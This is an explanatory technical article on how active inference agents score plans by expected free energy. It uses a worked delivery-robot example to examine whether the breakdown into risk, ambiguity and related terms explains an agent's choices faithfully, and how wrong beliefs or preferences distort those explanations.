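# Expected free energy explanations when an active inference agent's model is wrong or its preferences are learned

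## The expected free energy breakdown and the model it is computed from

Active inference is a theory of how an agent perceives its surroundings, learns about them and chooses what to do. Karl Friston and other neuroscientists developed it as an account of the brain, and researchers now also use it to build artificial agents. Such an agent uses a probabilistic model of its environment to infer the present state from its observations and to predict what would follow from each available plan. Da Costa, Parr and colleagues (2020), in *Active inference on discrete state-spaces*, describe both uses of the model as minimising a form of free energy. Variational free energy measures the fit between the model and the observations already received. Expected free energy scores possible courses of action in relation to the agent's preferences.

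Expected free energy, usually written G, is a sum of terms with names such as risk and ambiguity, all computed from numbers inside the agent. Advocates of active inference offer this breakdown into terms as a readable explanation of an agent's choice. An auditor, meaning anyone who reads the breakdown to judge why the agent acted and whether its goals are acceptable, first has to know what each term measures and which numbers go into it.

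### The environment and the agent's model of it

The generative process is the real environment that produces the agent's observations. The generative model is the agent's probabilistic model of how hidden states produce observations and how actions change those states. A hidden state is a feature of the situation that the agent cannot observe directly and has to infer.

Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025), in *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, define both the generative process and the generative model in full. Their generative process is a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard formalism for decisions under uncertainty. It consists of finite sets of states, observations and actions, a transition function, which gives the probability of each next state for every state and action, and an emission function, which gives the probability of each observation in every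 state. The generative model has the same structure, but it is the agent's joint probability distribution over observations, states, policies and the model's own parameters. A policy, in this literature, is a sequence of actions that the agent evaluates as a plan. The parameters approximate the environment's transition and emission functions, and the agent has to learn them from experience, so the model of an agent new to its environment does not yet capture either function.

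Writers mark the difference between the process and the model in their notation. *Active Inference, epistemic value, and vicarious trial and error* uses R for the process and P for the model. Tschantz, Baltieri and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling active inference*, set the true dynamics in upright type and the agent's model of them in italics. Sajid, Ball and colleagues (2019), in *Active inference*, write s* for the true state, which the agent never has access to, and s for the agent's stand-in. In their diagram, the process and the model share only the observations.

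The states in the model also do not have to match states of the world one for one. An agent usually works with far fewer states than its environment has, as van Oostrum, Langer and Ay (2024) point out in *A Concise Mathematical Description of Active Inference in Discrete Time*. Da Costa and colleagues allow for hidden states that "may or may not exist in the external world". They also use "belief" narrowly to mean a probability distribution over some variable, such as the agent's current position. The term does not imply an opinion that the agent could put into words.

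### The parts of a discrete model

For example, a delivery robot might have to carry a parcel by one of two routes. The hidden state is whether the road it ends up on is clear or blocked, and the outcome it observes is an intact or a damaged parcel. A model of this kind, with a finite number of states and outcomes, has five parts, usually labelled A to E in the literature.

| Part | What it holds | In the delivery robot |
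|---|---|---|
| A | The probability of each observation in each hidden state | Intact with probability 0.95 on a clear road and 0.20 on a blocked road |
| B | The probability of each next state, given the present state and the action | A clear road with probability 0.9 after taking route 1, and 0.6 after taking route 2 |
| C | The preference distribution | 0.9 for intact, 0.1 for damaged |
| D | Beliefs about the state at the start | Certainty that the trip begins at the depot |
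| E | Habits: the weight of each policy before the agent scores it | Equal weight for both routes |

The agent starts from D. B then "predicts future hidden states under candidate actions", in the words of *Beyond the Post Hoc User Study* (2026), a paper that models visual decision-making. A maps those predicted states to outcomes, and C scores the outcomes. For route 1, the robot predicts a clear road with probability 0.9, so it predicts an intact parcel with probability 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.875. For route 2, the same calculation gives 0.65.

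C works as a target, although it looks like a forecast. The 0.9 in the robot's preference distribution is how strongly the robot seeks an intact parcel, whatever it expects to happen. Authors differ on where to put this distribution. Van Oostrum and colleagues keep it separate from the generative model and assume that the agent simply has it. Da Costa and colleagues put it inside the model, as an optimism bias that makes preferred sensations more probable, so the agent believes it is likely to work towards what it prefers. Either way, the distribution belongs to the agent. Sajid and colleagues contrast this with reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns to maximise a numerical reward signal. They say that under active inference, how rewarding an outcome is depends on the agent that observes it and not on the environment.

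The same authors show how to express a preference distribution in terms of utility. The preferred probability of an outcome is an exponential function of its utility, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one, so only differences in utility matter. The robot's preferences of 0.9 and 0.1 therefore mean that an intact parcel has a utility ln 9, or about 2.2 units of log probability, higher than a damaged one. A designer set those numbers by hand in this example, but other agents learn their preferences from experience or data.

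The same letter can mean different things in different papers. *Active Inference and Intentional Behaviour* (Friston, Salvatori and colleagues, 2023) uses a capital C for transitions between paths and a lowercase c for preferences.

### Variational free energy

Once the agent has received an observation o, it needs a new belief about the hidden state s. Write q(s) for that belief and p(o, s) for the joint probability of observation and state in the generative model. Variational free energy is

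F = Σₛ q(s) [ ln q(s) − ln p(o, s) ]

and the agent adopts the q(s) that makes F as small as possible. The reason for doing so appears when the formula takes another shape, which Sajid and colleagues derive step by step:

F = KL[ q(s) ‖ p(s|o) ] − ln p(o)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. For distributions x and y, it equals the sum of x ln(x/y) over all possibilities. It is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise, and with natural logarithms its unit is the nat. The divergence in F compares the agent's belief, q(s), with p(s|o), the belief that Bayes' rule gives under the agent's model. The other term, −ln p(o), is the surprise of the observation and does not depend on q(s). Minimising F therefore brings the agent's belief as close to the Bayesian one as its approximation method allows.

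Suppose the robot takes route 1 and the parcel arrives damaged. Under its model, a damaged parcel had probability 0.125, of which 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045 came from a clear road. Bayes' rule lowers the probability of a clear road from 0.9 to 0.045/0.125 = 0.36. At that belief, F is 2.079 nats, which is the surprise alone. If the robot kept its belief at 0.9, F would be 2.718 nats. The update is correct given A, B and D, but different numbers in them would have made a different update correct.

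### Expected free energy in its two common forms

Variational free energy needs an observation, and a plan concerns observations that have not yet arrived. Sajid and colleagues describe the step from F to G as two changes to the formula. The agent averages over the outcomes that it predicts under a policy π, since it has no actual outcome to put in, and it brings in the preferred outcomes. If inference is exact, the result is

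G(π) = Σ q(o, s|π) [ ln q(s|π) − ln q(s|o, π) − ln C(o) ]

where the sum runs over all pairs of outcome and state, q(s|π) is the state that the agent predicts under the policy, and q(s|o, π) is the belief it expects to hold after seeing o. Lower values are better. *Normative active inference* (2025), which applies the framework to AI governance, remarks that G can take several arrangements, each of which describes a different imperative that the agent follows. Two of them dominate the literature.

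Splitting the bracket after its second logarithm gives the first:

G(π) = − Σₒ q(o|π) KL[ q(s|o, π) ‖ q(s|π) ] − Σₒ q(o|π) ln C(o)

Without their minus signs, the first sum is epistemic value and the second is pragmatic value. Epistemic value is the information about hidden states that the agent expects to gain, measured by how far each possible outcome would move its belief. Pragmatic value is the expected log probability of the predicted outcomes under the agent's preferences. *Inferential planning in the frontal cortex* uses these names, while van Oostrum and colleagues call the two quantities information gain and utility, and Tschantz and colleagues call them intrinsic and extrinsic value.

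Every distribution in this formula is the agent's own. The agent computes q(s|π) from B and D, and q(o|π) and q(s|o, π) from A, B and D. C(o) is its preference distribution.

To reach the other arrangement, apply Bayes' rule inside the bracket. The ratio of q(s|π) to q(s|o, π) equals the ratio of q(o|π) to p(o|s), so the three logarithms become ln q(o|π) − ln p(o|s) − ln C(o). Grouping the outer two gives

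G(π) = KL[ q(o|π) ‖ C(o) ] + Σₛ q(s|π) H[ p(o|s) ]

where H is entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in a distribution. The divergence is risk: how far the outcomes that the agent predicts lie from those it prefers. The sum is ambiguity: the uncertainty about observations that the agent expects to remain even if it knew the hidden state. Here too the agent holds everything. The prediction q(o|π) comes from A, B and D, the target is C, and p(o|s) is the agent's own A, which may or may not resemble the emission function of the environment. If the road on route 1 is in fact blocked one morning, and the robot has observed nothing to suggest it, no term in either formula changes.

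Van Oostrum and colleagues prove that the two forms are equal, but theorists still dispute which form, if any, is the right starting point. Da Costa and colleagues start from a variant that defines risk over hidden states, and derive the version over outcomes by assuming that a further divergence is close to zero. For agents that are still learning A and B, Torresan and colleagues subtract two novelty terms, which measure the information a policy is expected to yield about those parameters. The delivery robot learns no parameters and has preferences over outcomes, so the two forms above are enough.

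Da Costa and colleagues also show what G reduces to when parts of it are removed. Without preferences, it reduces to information gain, and the agent acts only to learn. Without ambiguity, it becomes KL control, an engineering method that steers predicted outcomes towards a target distribution. If the information term is removed too, the agent maximises expected utility, as in economics.

### The breakdown for the two routes

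Putting the robot's numbers into both formulas gives the following, with all terms in nats.

| | Route 1 | Route 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted probability of a clear road | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Predicted probability of an intact parcel | 0.875 | 0.65 |
| Risk | 0.003 | 0.227 |
| Ambiguity | 0.229 | 0.319 |
| Epistemic value | 0.148 | 0.328 |
| Pragmatic value | −0.380 | −0.874 |
| G, from either pair of terms | 0.232 | 0.546 |

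Route 1 has the lower G, by 0.314 nats, and risk accounts for about 70 per cent of the difference. On route 1 the robot predicts 0.875 intact and 0.125 damaged, close to its preferred 0.9 and 0.1, whereas on route 2 it predicts damage more than a third of the time. The rest of the difference is ambiguity. A clear road leaves 0.199 nats of uncertainty about the parcel and a blocked road leaves 0.500, and the robot assigns a higher probability to a blocked road on route 2. An auditor could say that the robot took route 1 because it expected results closer to its preferences there, and fewer situations in which the parcel's condition is hard to predict.

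"Risk" in this table measures how far the predicted outcomes are from the preference distribution, not how likely damage is. The robot expects one parcel in eight to arrive damaged on route 1, yet the risk is almost zero because the preference distribution has nearly the same damage rate. If there were a third road that the robot knew to be clear, it would predict a 0.95 probability of the parcel arriving intact. The risk would be 0.017, higher than on route 1, because 0.95 is above the preferred probability. G would still be lower, at 0.215, because ambiguity would fall to 0.199. Sajid and colleagues note that matching a distribution is a different aim from maximising a reward, which would have the agent spend all its time in the most rewarding state. An auditor who reads the risk term by itself may therefore draw the wrong conclusion, since a higher risk figure can go with a safer parcel.

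Epistemic and pragmatic value explain the same choice differently. Epistemic value favours route 2 by 0.180 nats because the robot is less sure about the road there and would learn more from the state of the parcel. On route 1, an intact parcel would raise its belief that the road is clear only from 0.9 to 0.977. A damaged parcel would lower that belief to 0.36, but the robot expects damage in only one case out of eight. Pragmatic value favours route 1 by 0.494 nats, which outweighs the difference in epistemic value. In this explanation, the robot gave up a chance to learn more for the sake of the parcel, whereas under risk and ambiguity both terms favoured route 1 and there was no trade-off. Both breakdowns are arithmetically correct and give the same G.

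### From scores to a choice

A score is not yet an action. The agent turns its values of G into probabilities with a softmax function, which takes the exponential of each score and rescales the results so that they add up to one:

P(π) = exp( −γ G(π) ) / Σ exp( −γ G(π′) )

The sum in the denominator runs over all the policies the agent considers. The precision parameter γ sets how sharply the probabilities respond to differences in G. As γ grows, the softmax approaches a rule that gives all the probability to the best policy. Da Costa and colleagues interpret γ as the agent's confidence in selecting a policy and connect it with dopamine. Sajid and colleagues use its inverse, β = 1/γ, which they call a temperature, and note that agents often infer β along with the other quantities they infer.

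The gap of 0.314 nats is small, so with γ = 1 the robot gives route 1 a probability of only 0.58. The probability rises to 0.78 with γ = 4 and above 0.99 with γ = 16. How the robot uses these probabilities depends on the implementation. Van Oostrum and colleagues have the agent sample a policy according to its probability, so at γ = 1 the robot would take route 2 on about four trips in ten, with the same breakdown each time. Torresan and colleagues add up the probabilities of all the policies that recommend each action and take the action with the highest total, so the robot would always take route 1. An auditor who sees the robot on route 2 has to know which rule it uses before asking what the breakdown fails to explain.

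For plans of several steps, the agent usually sums G over the future time steps. Van Oostrum and colleagues work through a standard test case, the T-maze, in which one arm holds a reward, the other holds a loss, and a cue at a separate location reveals which is which. The agent starts in the centre, considers both arms equally likely to hold the reward, and plans two moves ahead. In their table of policy probabilities, the plans that start by going to the cue have a total probability of about 0.30, compared with 0.27 for each arm and 0.15 for staying in the centre. The most probable single plan, at 0.091, is to go to the cue and stay there. An agent that goes to the cue does not stay, however, because it carries out only the first action of a plan and then computes G again. Once it has seen the cue, it has nothing left to learn about the reward's location, so epistemic value drops to zero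 and the rewarded arm becomes the most probable choice. A breakdown of G therefore explains only the decision it was computed for.

If the agent has habits, it applies them at this last stage by multiplying each policy's exponential by that policy's weight in E before rescaling. Some versions also include the variational free energy of past observations under each policy, though van Oostrum and colleagues argue that this affects the next action only where habits tie future actions to past ones. Suppose the robot's habits give route 2 three times the weight of route 1, and γ is 1. The probability of route 1 drops from 0.58 to 0.31, so the robot will usually take the route with the worse score. Risk, ambiguity and G stay as they are in the table because none of them contains E. For an agent with habits, the breakdown of G therefore gives only part of the reason for its choice, and the auditor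 also needs E and γ.

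## What proponents say the breakdown explains

Advocates of active inference claim that the breakdown explains a choice as well as listing the terms behind it. In *Designing explainable artificial intelligence with active inference*, Albarracin, Hipólito and colleagues (2023) write that committing to a generative model "dissolves the explainability problem", because anyone can then read the agent's beliefs directly and follow how they change. They contrast this with deep neural networks, whose users see the inputs and outputs but struggle to follow the computation in between. In a generative model, the designer labels each factor, so a reader can see what it contributes. The paper is a proposal and reports no experiment. All seven authors list an affiliation with VERSES, a company that develops AI based on active inference.

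Much of the claim holds for a model as small as the delivery robot's. An auditor can print the robot's tables, find the 0.9 probability of a clear road on route 1, and recompute G by hand. However, Albarracin and colleagues say that the person who interprets and audits the system has to be "fluent in the operation of such models".

### Faithfulness to the calculation and truth about the world

An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes the calculation that produced the choice, and true about the world if the beliefs in it match the generative process. An explanation can have one of these properties without the other. If route 1 is blocked and the robot doesn't know, the explanation that it took route 1 because it predicted an intact parcel with probability 0.875 is faithful but not true about the world, since the real probability on a blocked road is 0.20. If a strong habit sent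 the robot along route 1 instead, a technician might say it went that way because the road is usually clear. That explanation may be true about the world but unfaithful, because the choice came from habit.

Direct access to an agent's beliefs ensures only that an explanation is faithful to them. Albarracin and colleagues write that their proposed system could also identify potential biases or errors in its own decisions, and that its explanations would foster trust. But the robot's 0.9 looks the same whether it is right or wrong. To find an error, someone has to compare the number with something else, such as a record of how often the road was clear. The researchers partly concede this when they call for research on methods to audit such systems and find their biases.

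The calculation of G does not use the labels on the model's variables. If a designer swapped the words "clear" and "blocked" throughout the robot's model and left every number in place, every value of G would stay the same. An auditor who reads "clear road" in a breakdown is therefore relying on the designer's judgement that this variable tracks clear roads.

### Layers that report on the agent's beliefs

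Albarracin and colleagues also want the agent to monitor and report on itself. They adapt a three-level model from earlier research on introspection. The first level infers the state of the environment and selects actions. The second uses the first level's estimates as data and controls attention, and the third infers where that attention is directed. An interface, possibly a large language model, then describes the agent's internal states in ordinary language.

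Each of these additions is another model that can be wrong. The second level draws an inference from the beliefs below it using its own parameters, so bad parameters would produce a bad account even if those beliefs were good. The language model could supply a reason that is not in the calculation, and Albarracin and colleagues themselves count language models among black-box systems. The breakdown by itself is faithful by construction, but a sentence from the interface is faithful only if every layer beneath it has worked.

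Proponents cite *Understanding, Explanation, and Active Inference* (Parr and Pezzulo, 2021) as a proof of concept for self-report. It describes a simulated agent that answers questions about its own moves. The agent first solved a standard T-maze, then had to explain either its first or its second move. In the ordinary run, it went to the cue, learned that the reward was on the right, and went there. When asked about the first move, it said it had not known where the reward was and had explored the cue location. When asked about the second, it said it had known where the reward was and had gone to find it. Both answers matched the beliefs that Parr and Pezzulo had recorded during the run.

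Parr and Pezzulo treat self-explanation as inferring the reasons that best fit a sequence of choices, so the agent did not produce these answers by reading its values of G. Their model ties moves to phrases, so when asked about a first move to the cue, it predicts the words "did not know" and "explored". An agent that had gone to the cue out of habit would presumably have given the same answer.

In another simulation, the agent had to explain its behaviour even though it had not moved. It first said that it had not known where the reward was, yet had gone straight to the left arm. It then received its own words as observations and revised its beliefs to fit them. Its second explanation, that it had guessed the location and guessed wrong, was coherent, but none of it had happened. Parr and Pezzulo hypothesise that insight into one's own behaviour is confabulation that data constrain to varying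 degrees. If so, an auditor should give little weight to how coherent a self-report sounds and should check it against the record of the run.

### Tracing odd behaviour to beliefs or preferences

Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026) make explainability part of the definition of an agent in *Active Inference: A Method for Phenotyping Agency in AI Systems?* They say an agent acts on its own beliefs and desires, its actions follow rationally from its model of the world, and an observer can trace those actions back to its internal states. They argue that active inference agents meet this definition because an observer can retrace each step as the agent updates its beliefs, calculates G and chooses a policy. They borrow the term "phenotyping" from computational psychiatry, in which researchers build a model that reproduces the symptoms of a disorder and then look for the parameters that explain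 them.

The authors apply the same method to agents that behave oddly. They reason that because the agent always minimises expected free energy, unexpected behaviour comes from mis-specified beliefs, unusual preferences or incorrect model assumptions, not from the decision mechanism. Rationality is "guaranteed given the agent's generative model". This guarantees only consistency, so an agent with absurd beliefs is rational in this sense as long as its choices follow from them. Wilson and colleagues accept this, writing that an agent cannot model the world without some belief about it, and that having the model matters, not its correctness.

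Even the guarantee of consistency needs a qualification. If the delivery robot's beliefs and preferences are flawless, it can still take the route with the worse score because of its habits (E) or because it samples policies at a low precision (γ). An auditor who followed Wilson and colleagues' diagnosis would look for the fault in the wrong place unless they broadened "model assumptions" to include E and γ.

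### Empowerment in a simplified T-maze

Wilson and colleagues illustrate their argument with a smaller T-maze than usual. The agent can go left, right or to the cue. One arm holds cheese and the other a shock. The cheese is equally likely to be in either arm, and a sign at the cue points to it. Once the agent has entered an arm, every later action brings the same observation again. The agent plans only one step ahead, so it cannot choose the cue as a way to reach the cheese. It still prefers the cue because going there yields one bit of information, enough to determine which arm holds the cheese.

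At each point, the authors measure the agent's empowerment, a quantity that one of them, Daniel Polani, introduced with two colleagues in 2005 to express how much control an agent has over what it will observe:

Empowerment = max I(A; O′)

A is the action, O′ is the next observation, and I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing either the action or the observation reduces uncertainty about the other. The maximum is over all the probability distributions the agent could use to choose its actions. Empowerment is high when different actions lead to observations that the agent can tell apart.

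| Situation | What the agent predicts | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | Cheese or shock with equal probability after going left, and the same after going right; one of two signs at the cue | 1 bit |
| In an arm, having found cheese | Cheese, whatever it does | 0 bits |
| At the cue, with the sign pointing left | Cheese on the left, shock on the right, the same sign at the cue | log₂ 3, about 1.585 bits |

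At the start, the agent predicts the same results from going left and going right, so it has only two distinguishable options and its empowerment is log₂ 2, or 1 bit. In the trap, it has only one option. After the cue, all three actions lead to different observations, which gives the highest empowerment possible with three actions. Wilson and colleagues call these intermediate, low and high agency, and conclude that exploration increases empowerment without the designer adding it as a separate goal.

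These values also depend on how the designer codes the observations. In the version of the maze that comes with pymdp, a software package for active inference, each observation is one of 24 combinations of position, reward and context. Every action then leads to a different set of observations, so empowerment is at its maximum before the agent has learned anything. The smaller maze was built to avoid this.

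They also distinguish two versions of the measure. Objective empowerment uses the true probabilities of observations given actions, and measures how much control an agent could have in principle. Subjective empowerment uses the agent's own beliefs about those probabilities, and measures how much control it believes it has. The more accurate the beliefs, the closer the two values are. In the demonstration, the authors set the agent's transition beliefs to the true distribution by hand, so the two values are equal throughout.

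The demonstration therefore does not test what happens when the model is wrong. Suppose the sign at the cue pointed left or right at random and the agent still trusted it. After reading the sign, the agent would have a subjective empowerment of 1.585 bits, as before. But either arm would hold the cheese half the time, so objective empowerment would still be 1 bit. The agent's breakdown would show information gained from the trip to the cue, although the trip provided none. Wilson and colleagues point out that researchers know the true probabilities in small simulated environments but usually not in large, complex ones, so outside the simulation an auditor may have only the subjective figure.

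### What the reader has to compare the breakdown with

Wilson and colleagues note that an agent in the same maze would go left or right first if it preferred to see the same observation twice in a row, and that an agent that made errors in inference or learning might do so too. The move would look the same to an outside observer, but an auditor with access to the model could check whether the preference distribution or the transition beliefs were unusual. A network that maps observations straight to actions doesn't separate preferences from beliefs in this way.

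But "unusual" implies a standard, and the breakdown shows the auditor which number to check without supplying that standard. If the delivery robot starts taking route 2, an auditor may find that its probability that the route is clear has risen from 0.6 to 0.95. This explains the change, but the auditor needs information about the road to tell whether the new belief reflects a fault or a newly repaired road. If the beliefs are unchanged and the robot now gives an intact parcel a preferred probability of 0.3, the auditor needs a statement of what the owner or the customers want.

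Separate research on robots that plan makes this comparison part of the definition of an explanation. In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017) criticise earlier systems for explaining plans only in terms of their own model, which they call a soliloquy, because the listener usually has a different model of the task. A plan needs explaining when it is the best plan in the robot's model but not in the listener's. The explanation is a set of corrections to the listener's model that brings the plan closer to being the best one there too. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, a 2024 book, keeps nearly the same definition but requires the plan to be the best one in the corrected model.

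Their main example is a robot called Fetch, which has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it moves, or it may topple over. A person who does not know this sees it pick up a block, tuck its arm, move and put the block down, and tucking the arm looks pointless. The shortest complete explanation is that moving requires a tucked arm. But if the person later learns that moving also requires a lowered torso, and does not know that tucking the arm lowers it, the plan stops making sense again. An explanation that stated both of those facts at the outset would avoid this problem. In their tests on a planning problem called Rover, the two models differed in ten places, and one or two corrections were enough to explain the plan.

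This idea is not restricted to that kind of planner. The survey *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) describes model reconciliation as independent of how a system represents its model, and *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) adds that preferences could count as part of the model. Suppose a dispatcher agrees with the delivery robot on everything except the probability that route 2 is clear, which the dispatcher puts at 0.95. By the dispatcher's figures, G is 0.215 for route 2 and 0.232 for route 1, so the robot's choice of route 1 is puzzling. The full breakdown would give the dispatcher eight terms to read, while reconciliation would give only the number they disagree on, the robot's probability of 0.6 that route 2 is clear.

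But if the dispatcher was right about route 2, this explanation replaces a true belief with a false one. Chakraborti and colleagues allow only corrections that agree with the robot's model. In their tests, they created the listener's model by randomly deleting parts of the robot's, so every difference was a gap in the listener's knowledge and the robot's model was right by design, as the agent's was in the T-maze of Wilson and colleagues. Chakraborti and colleagues mention that the listener could negotiate and have the robot's model updated instead, and that where nobody knows the truth, explaining a plan may require considering several models and narrowing them down through dialogue. They also warn that a planner free to depart from its own model could give explanations that are false according to that model.

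### Whether people can read a breakdown

Whether a faithful breakdown helps also depends on the reader. The closest evidence comes from studies of reward decomposition, a similar technique in reinforcement learning. The designer sorts rewards into types, and the agent learns a separate estimate of future reward for each type. The agent uses the sum of the estimates to choose an action, and the reader sees the estimates as a bar chart. Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, call the method faithful because the agent uses these estimates to decide, whereas methods applied after training may misrepresent what the agent learned.

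Researchers trained agents with different priorities to drive on a simulated highway and to play Pacman, then asked participants to identify each agent's top priority. Participants who saw reward bars did better, and the bars helped more than a selection of the agent's most decisive moments. When agents had similar priorities, showing both worked best.

The Pacman agents also show that it is hard to infer an agent's priorities from its reward settings alone. A normal pill was worth 1 point and a ghost at least 20, yet the agent with unweighted rewards focused on normal pills because the maze was full of them. Septon and colleagues had to watch several full games alongside the agents' estimates before they could say what each agent preferred.

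Participants in that study had to understand the agent, but they were not asked whether its estimates were correct. An earlier experiment, reported in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019), comes closer to that question. In it, 124 people without a background in AI saw a simple strategy game in which an agent chose what to attack at 14 decision points. One group saw only the game, and the others also saw reward bars, saliency maps or both. Saliency maps highlight the parts of the input that most affected the agent's estimates. Participants then described how the agent made its decisions. Those who had seen reward bars gave significantly better descriptions than those who had not, but of the individual groups, only the one that saw both aids did significantly better than the one that saw only the game.

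This agent also wrongly predicted large losses from friendly damage for many of its attacks on enemies. During training it had sometimes attacked friendly units at random in order to explore, and it learned to expect heavy penalties for doing so. The random attacks stopped after training, but the expectation remained. The reward bars reported these estimates accurately, so the explanation was faithful to the agent even though the prediction was wrong. Only eight participants noticed the error, all of them from the two groups that saw reward bars, and most people in those groups did not mention it. Those who looked for it could compare the bars with the game, where the trained agent appeared never to attack a friendly unit if it had any other option.

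More information did not always help, either. At three of the decision points, the group with both aids was the worst at predicting the agent's next move and the control group was the best. Some participants tried to account for everything they had seen, and others complained that it was confusing. Anderson and colleagues conclude that no single kind of explanation suits every situation or person.

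Albarracin and colleagues, Wilson and colleagues, and Parr and Pezzulo report no comparable study of people reading expected free energy explanations. The results for reward bars carry over only in part, because a reward bar stands for an event in the game, such as the loss of a fort, whereas risk and ambiguity are quantities from information theory, and "risk" has a meaning here that a newcomer would not guess. The readers also differ. Anderson and colleagues excluded anyone who had taken an AI course, and participants in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (2023), which also tested reward decomposition, rated their own AI proficiency as low on average. The fluent auditor whom Albarracin and colleagues have in mind might do better with risk and ambiguity than these participants would, but that is a guess that still needs to be tested.

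## How wrong beliefs change each term of the breakdown

Suppose the road on route 1 is clear on 40 per cent of trips, but the delivery robot believes it is clear on 90 per cent. The rest of its model is right, and its preferences stay at 0.9 for an intact parcel and 0.1 for a damaged one. An auditor who knows the true figure can put it into B, the robot's table of transition probabilities, and recompute every term.

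| | Route 1 as reported | Route 1 rescored | Route 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of a clear road | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Probability of an intact parcel | 0.875 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| Risk | 0.003 | 0.511 | 0.227 |
| Ambiguity | 0.229 | 0.380 | 0.319 |
| Epistemic value | 0.148 | 0.313 | 0.328 |
| Pragmatic value | −0.380 | −1.204 | −0.874 |
| G (rounded separately) | 0.232 | 0.890 | 0.546 |

With the true probability, route 2 is better by 0.344 nats. The explanation "low risk" accurately described the robot's calculation, but it was wrong about the road. Da Costa and colleagues write that minimising expected free energy "ensures preferred outcomes are realised", but that depends on the predictions being accurate. The robot chose the policy with the lowest G under its model, and half of its parcels will arrive damaged.

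The robot chose the wrong route only because its error was large. Both routes have the same A and C, so route 1 has the lower G whenever its road is clear more than 60 per cent of the time. If the true figure were 70 per cent, the robot would have picked the better route but still overstated that route's pragmatic value by 0.330 nats, so a good choice is weak evidence that the reasons given for it are accurate.

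### Transition beliefs, risk and pragmatic value

A wrong entry in B gives the robot wrong predictions about the road, and A turns these into wrong predictions about the parcel. A wrong belief in D about the starting state has the same effect. Write q(o|π) for the probability of an outcome that the agent predicts under a policy, and p*(o|π) for the true probability. The agent reports a pragmatic value of Σ q(o|π) ln C(o), and the correct figure is Σ p*(o|π) ln C(o). Subtracting the second from the first gives the error:

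Error = Σₒ [ q(o|π) − p*(o|π) ] ln C(o)

For route 1, the intact parcel contributes (0.875 − 0.5) × ln 0.9, or −0.040, and the damaged parcel contributes (0.125 − 0.5) × ln 0.1, or 0.863. The sum is 0.824 nats. It is large and positive because the robot underestimated the probability of damage, and the logarithm of that outcome's small preferred probability is a large negative number.

Both sets of probabilities add up to one, so with two outcomes, whatever the robot adds to one it takes from the other. The error is therefore the misplaced probability, 0.375, times the difference between the two log preferences, ln 9. Sharper preferences widen that difference. If the robot preferred an intact parcel with probability 0.99, the same false belief about the road would produce an error of 1.72 nats, and at 0.999 the error would be 2.59 nats. With preferences of 0.5 and 0.5, it would be zero. An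 auditor who wants to know how wrong an agent's beliefs are should compare probabilities, since an error in nats also depends on how strongly the agent prefers some outcomes to others.

Sharper preferences also make the agent more likely to act on its false belief. With the same false belief and a precision γ of 1, a preference of 0.99 for an intact parcel raises the probability of choosing route 1 from 0.58 to 0.70.

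The error in risk is 0.508 nats, which is smaller than the error in pragmatic value. Risk equals minus the pragmatic value, minus the entropy of the predicted outcomes, and the robot underestimated that entropy. It expected mostly intact parcels, with an entropy of 0.377 nats, but the parcel was really as likely to be intact as not, which gives 0.693. The difference of 0.316 offsets part of the error in pragmatic value. The robot also underestimated ambiguity, even though its A is correct, because it underestimated how often the road would be blocked. The total error is about 0.66 nats in both forms of the breakdown, but they divide it differently. The robot's estimates of risk and ambiguity were both too low, whereas it overestimated pragmatic value and underestimated epistemic value, which is how much it stood to learn on route 1.

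In *Active inference for action-unaware agents* (2025), agents start with a poor B and learn a better one. The expected free energy of their policies, averaged over ten agents, rises over the first 30 to 40 episodes. The paper attributes this to transition beliefs that do not yet match the environment, so the agent cannot accurately predict what a policy will do. Some of the rise could also come from the novelty terms, which shrink as the agent learns. An auditor who saw only the rising scores might conclude that the agent's plans were getting worse, when its estimates of them were improving.

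A wrong model of movement can also make a robot crash. Shafiei, Jesawada and colleagues tested this in *Distributionally Robust Free Energy Principle for Decision-Making* (2025) with small wheeled robots that had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles. They trained each robot's model on deliberately biased position data. The free energy in these experiments combines a divergence from a distribution centred on the goal with a penalty for obstacles, so it is closer to risk than to the full G. In simulation, an agent that made optimal decisions under the biased model crashed unless the shortest path happened to be free of obstacles, even when it planned further ahead.

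Their remedy considers every environment within a set divergence of the trained model and chooses the policy with the best worst case. Agents built this way reached the goal in all of the navigation experiments at the original setting. However, the designer must choose the size of the divergence. When the researchers raised it by 50 per cent, the agent became so averse to errors in its model that it headed straight for the goal and hit an obstacle. When the trained model matched the environment, the agent succeeded with the divergence set to zero. *Free-Energy Minimizing Policies Under Generative Model Ambiguity* (Shafiei, Rodrigues and Russo, 2026) proposes a similar worst-case calculation for errors in the generative model. In both papers, "ambiguity" means doubt about which model is right, whereas the ambiguity term in G takes the model as given.

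### Observation beliefs, ambiguity and epistemic value

Suppose the robot can check a roadside camera on route 2 before it sets out. It believes the camera is right 95 per cent of the time, but the camera is broken and reports "clear" or "blocked" at random. The robot has no preference between the two reports. It computes an ambiguity of 0.199 nats for checking the camera, but the true value is 0.693 nats. It also computes an epistemic value of 0.478 nats, but the true value is zero. The check therefore seems informative to the robot but is useless, like the random sign in the T-maze.

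The error then affects the next decision. A report of "clear" raises the robot's belief that route 2 is clear from 0.6 to 0.966, which lowers its G for route 2 to 0.212. That is just below the 0.232 it computes for route 1, so the robot switches to route 2 because of a random signal. The new breakdown shows low risk on route 2 and no sign that the camera is the problem. *Folie à deux as a cusp catastrophe in coupled active inference*, an account of shared psychosis, describes the same fault as excessive sensory precision, which makes an agent treat noise as real.

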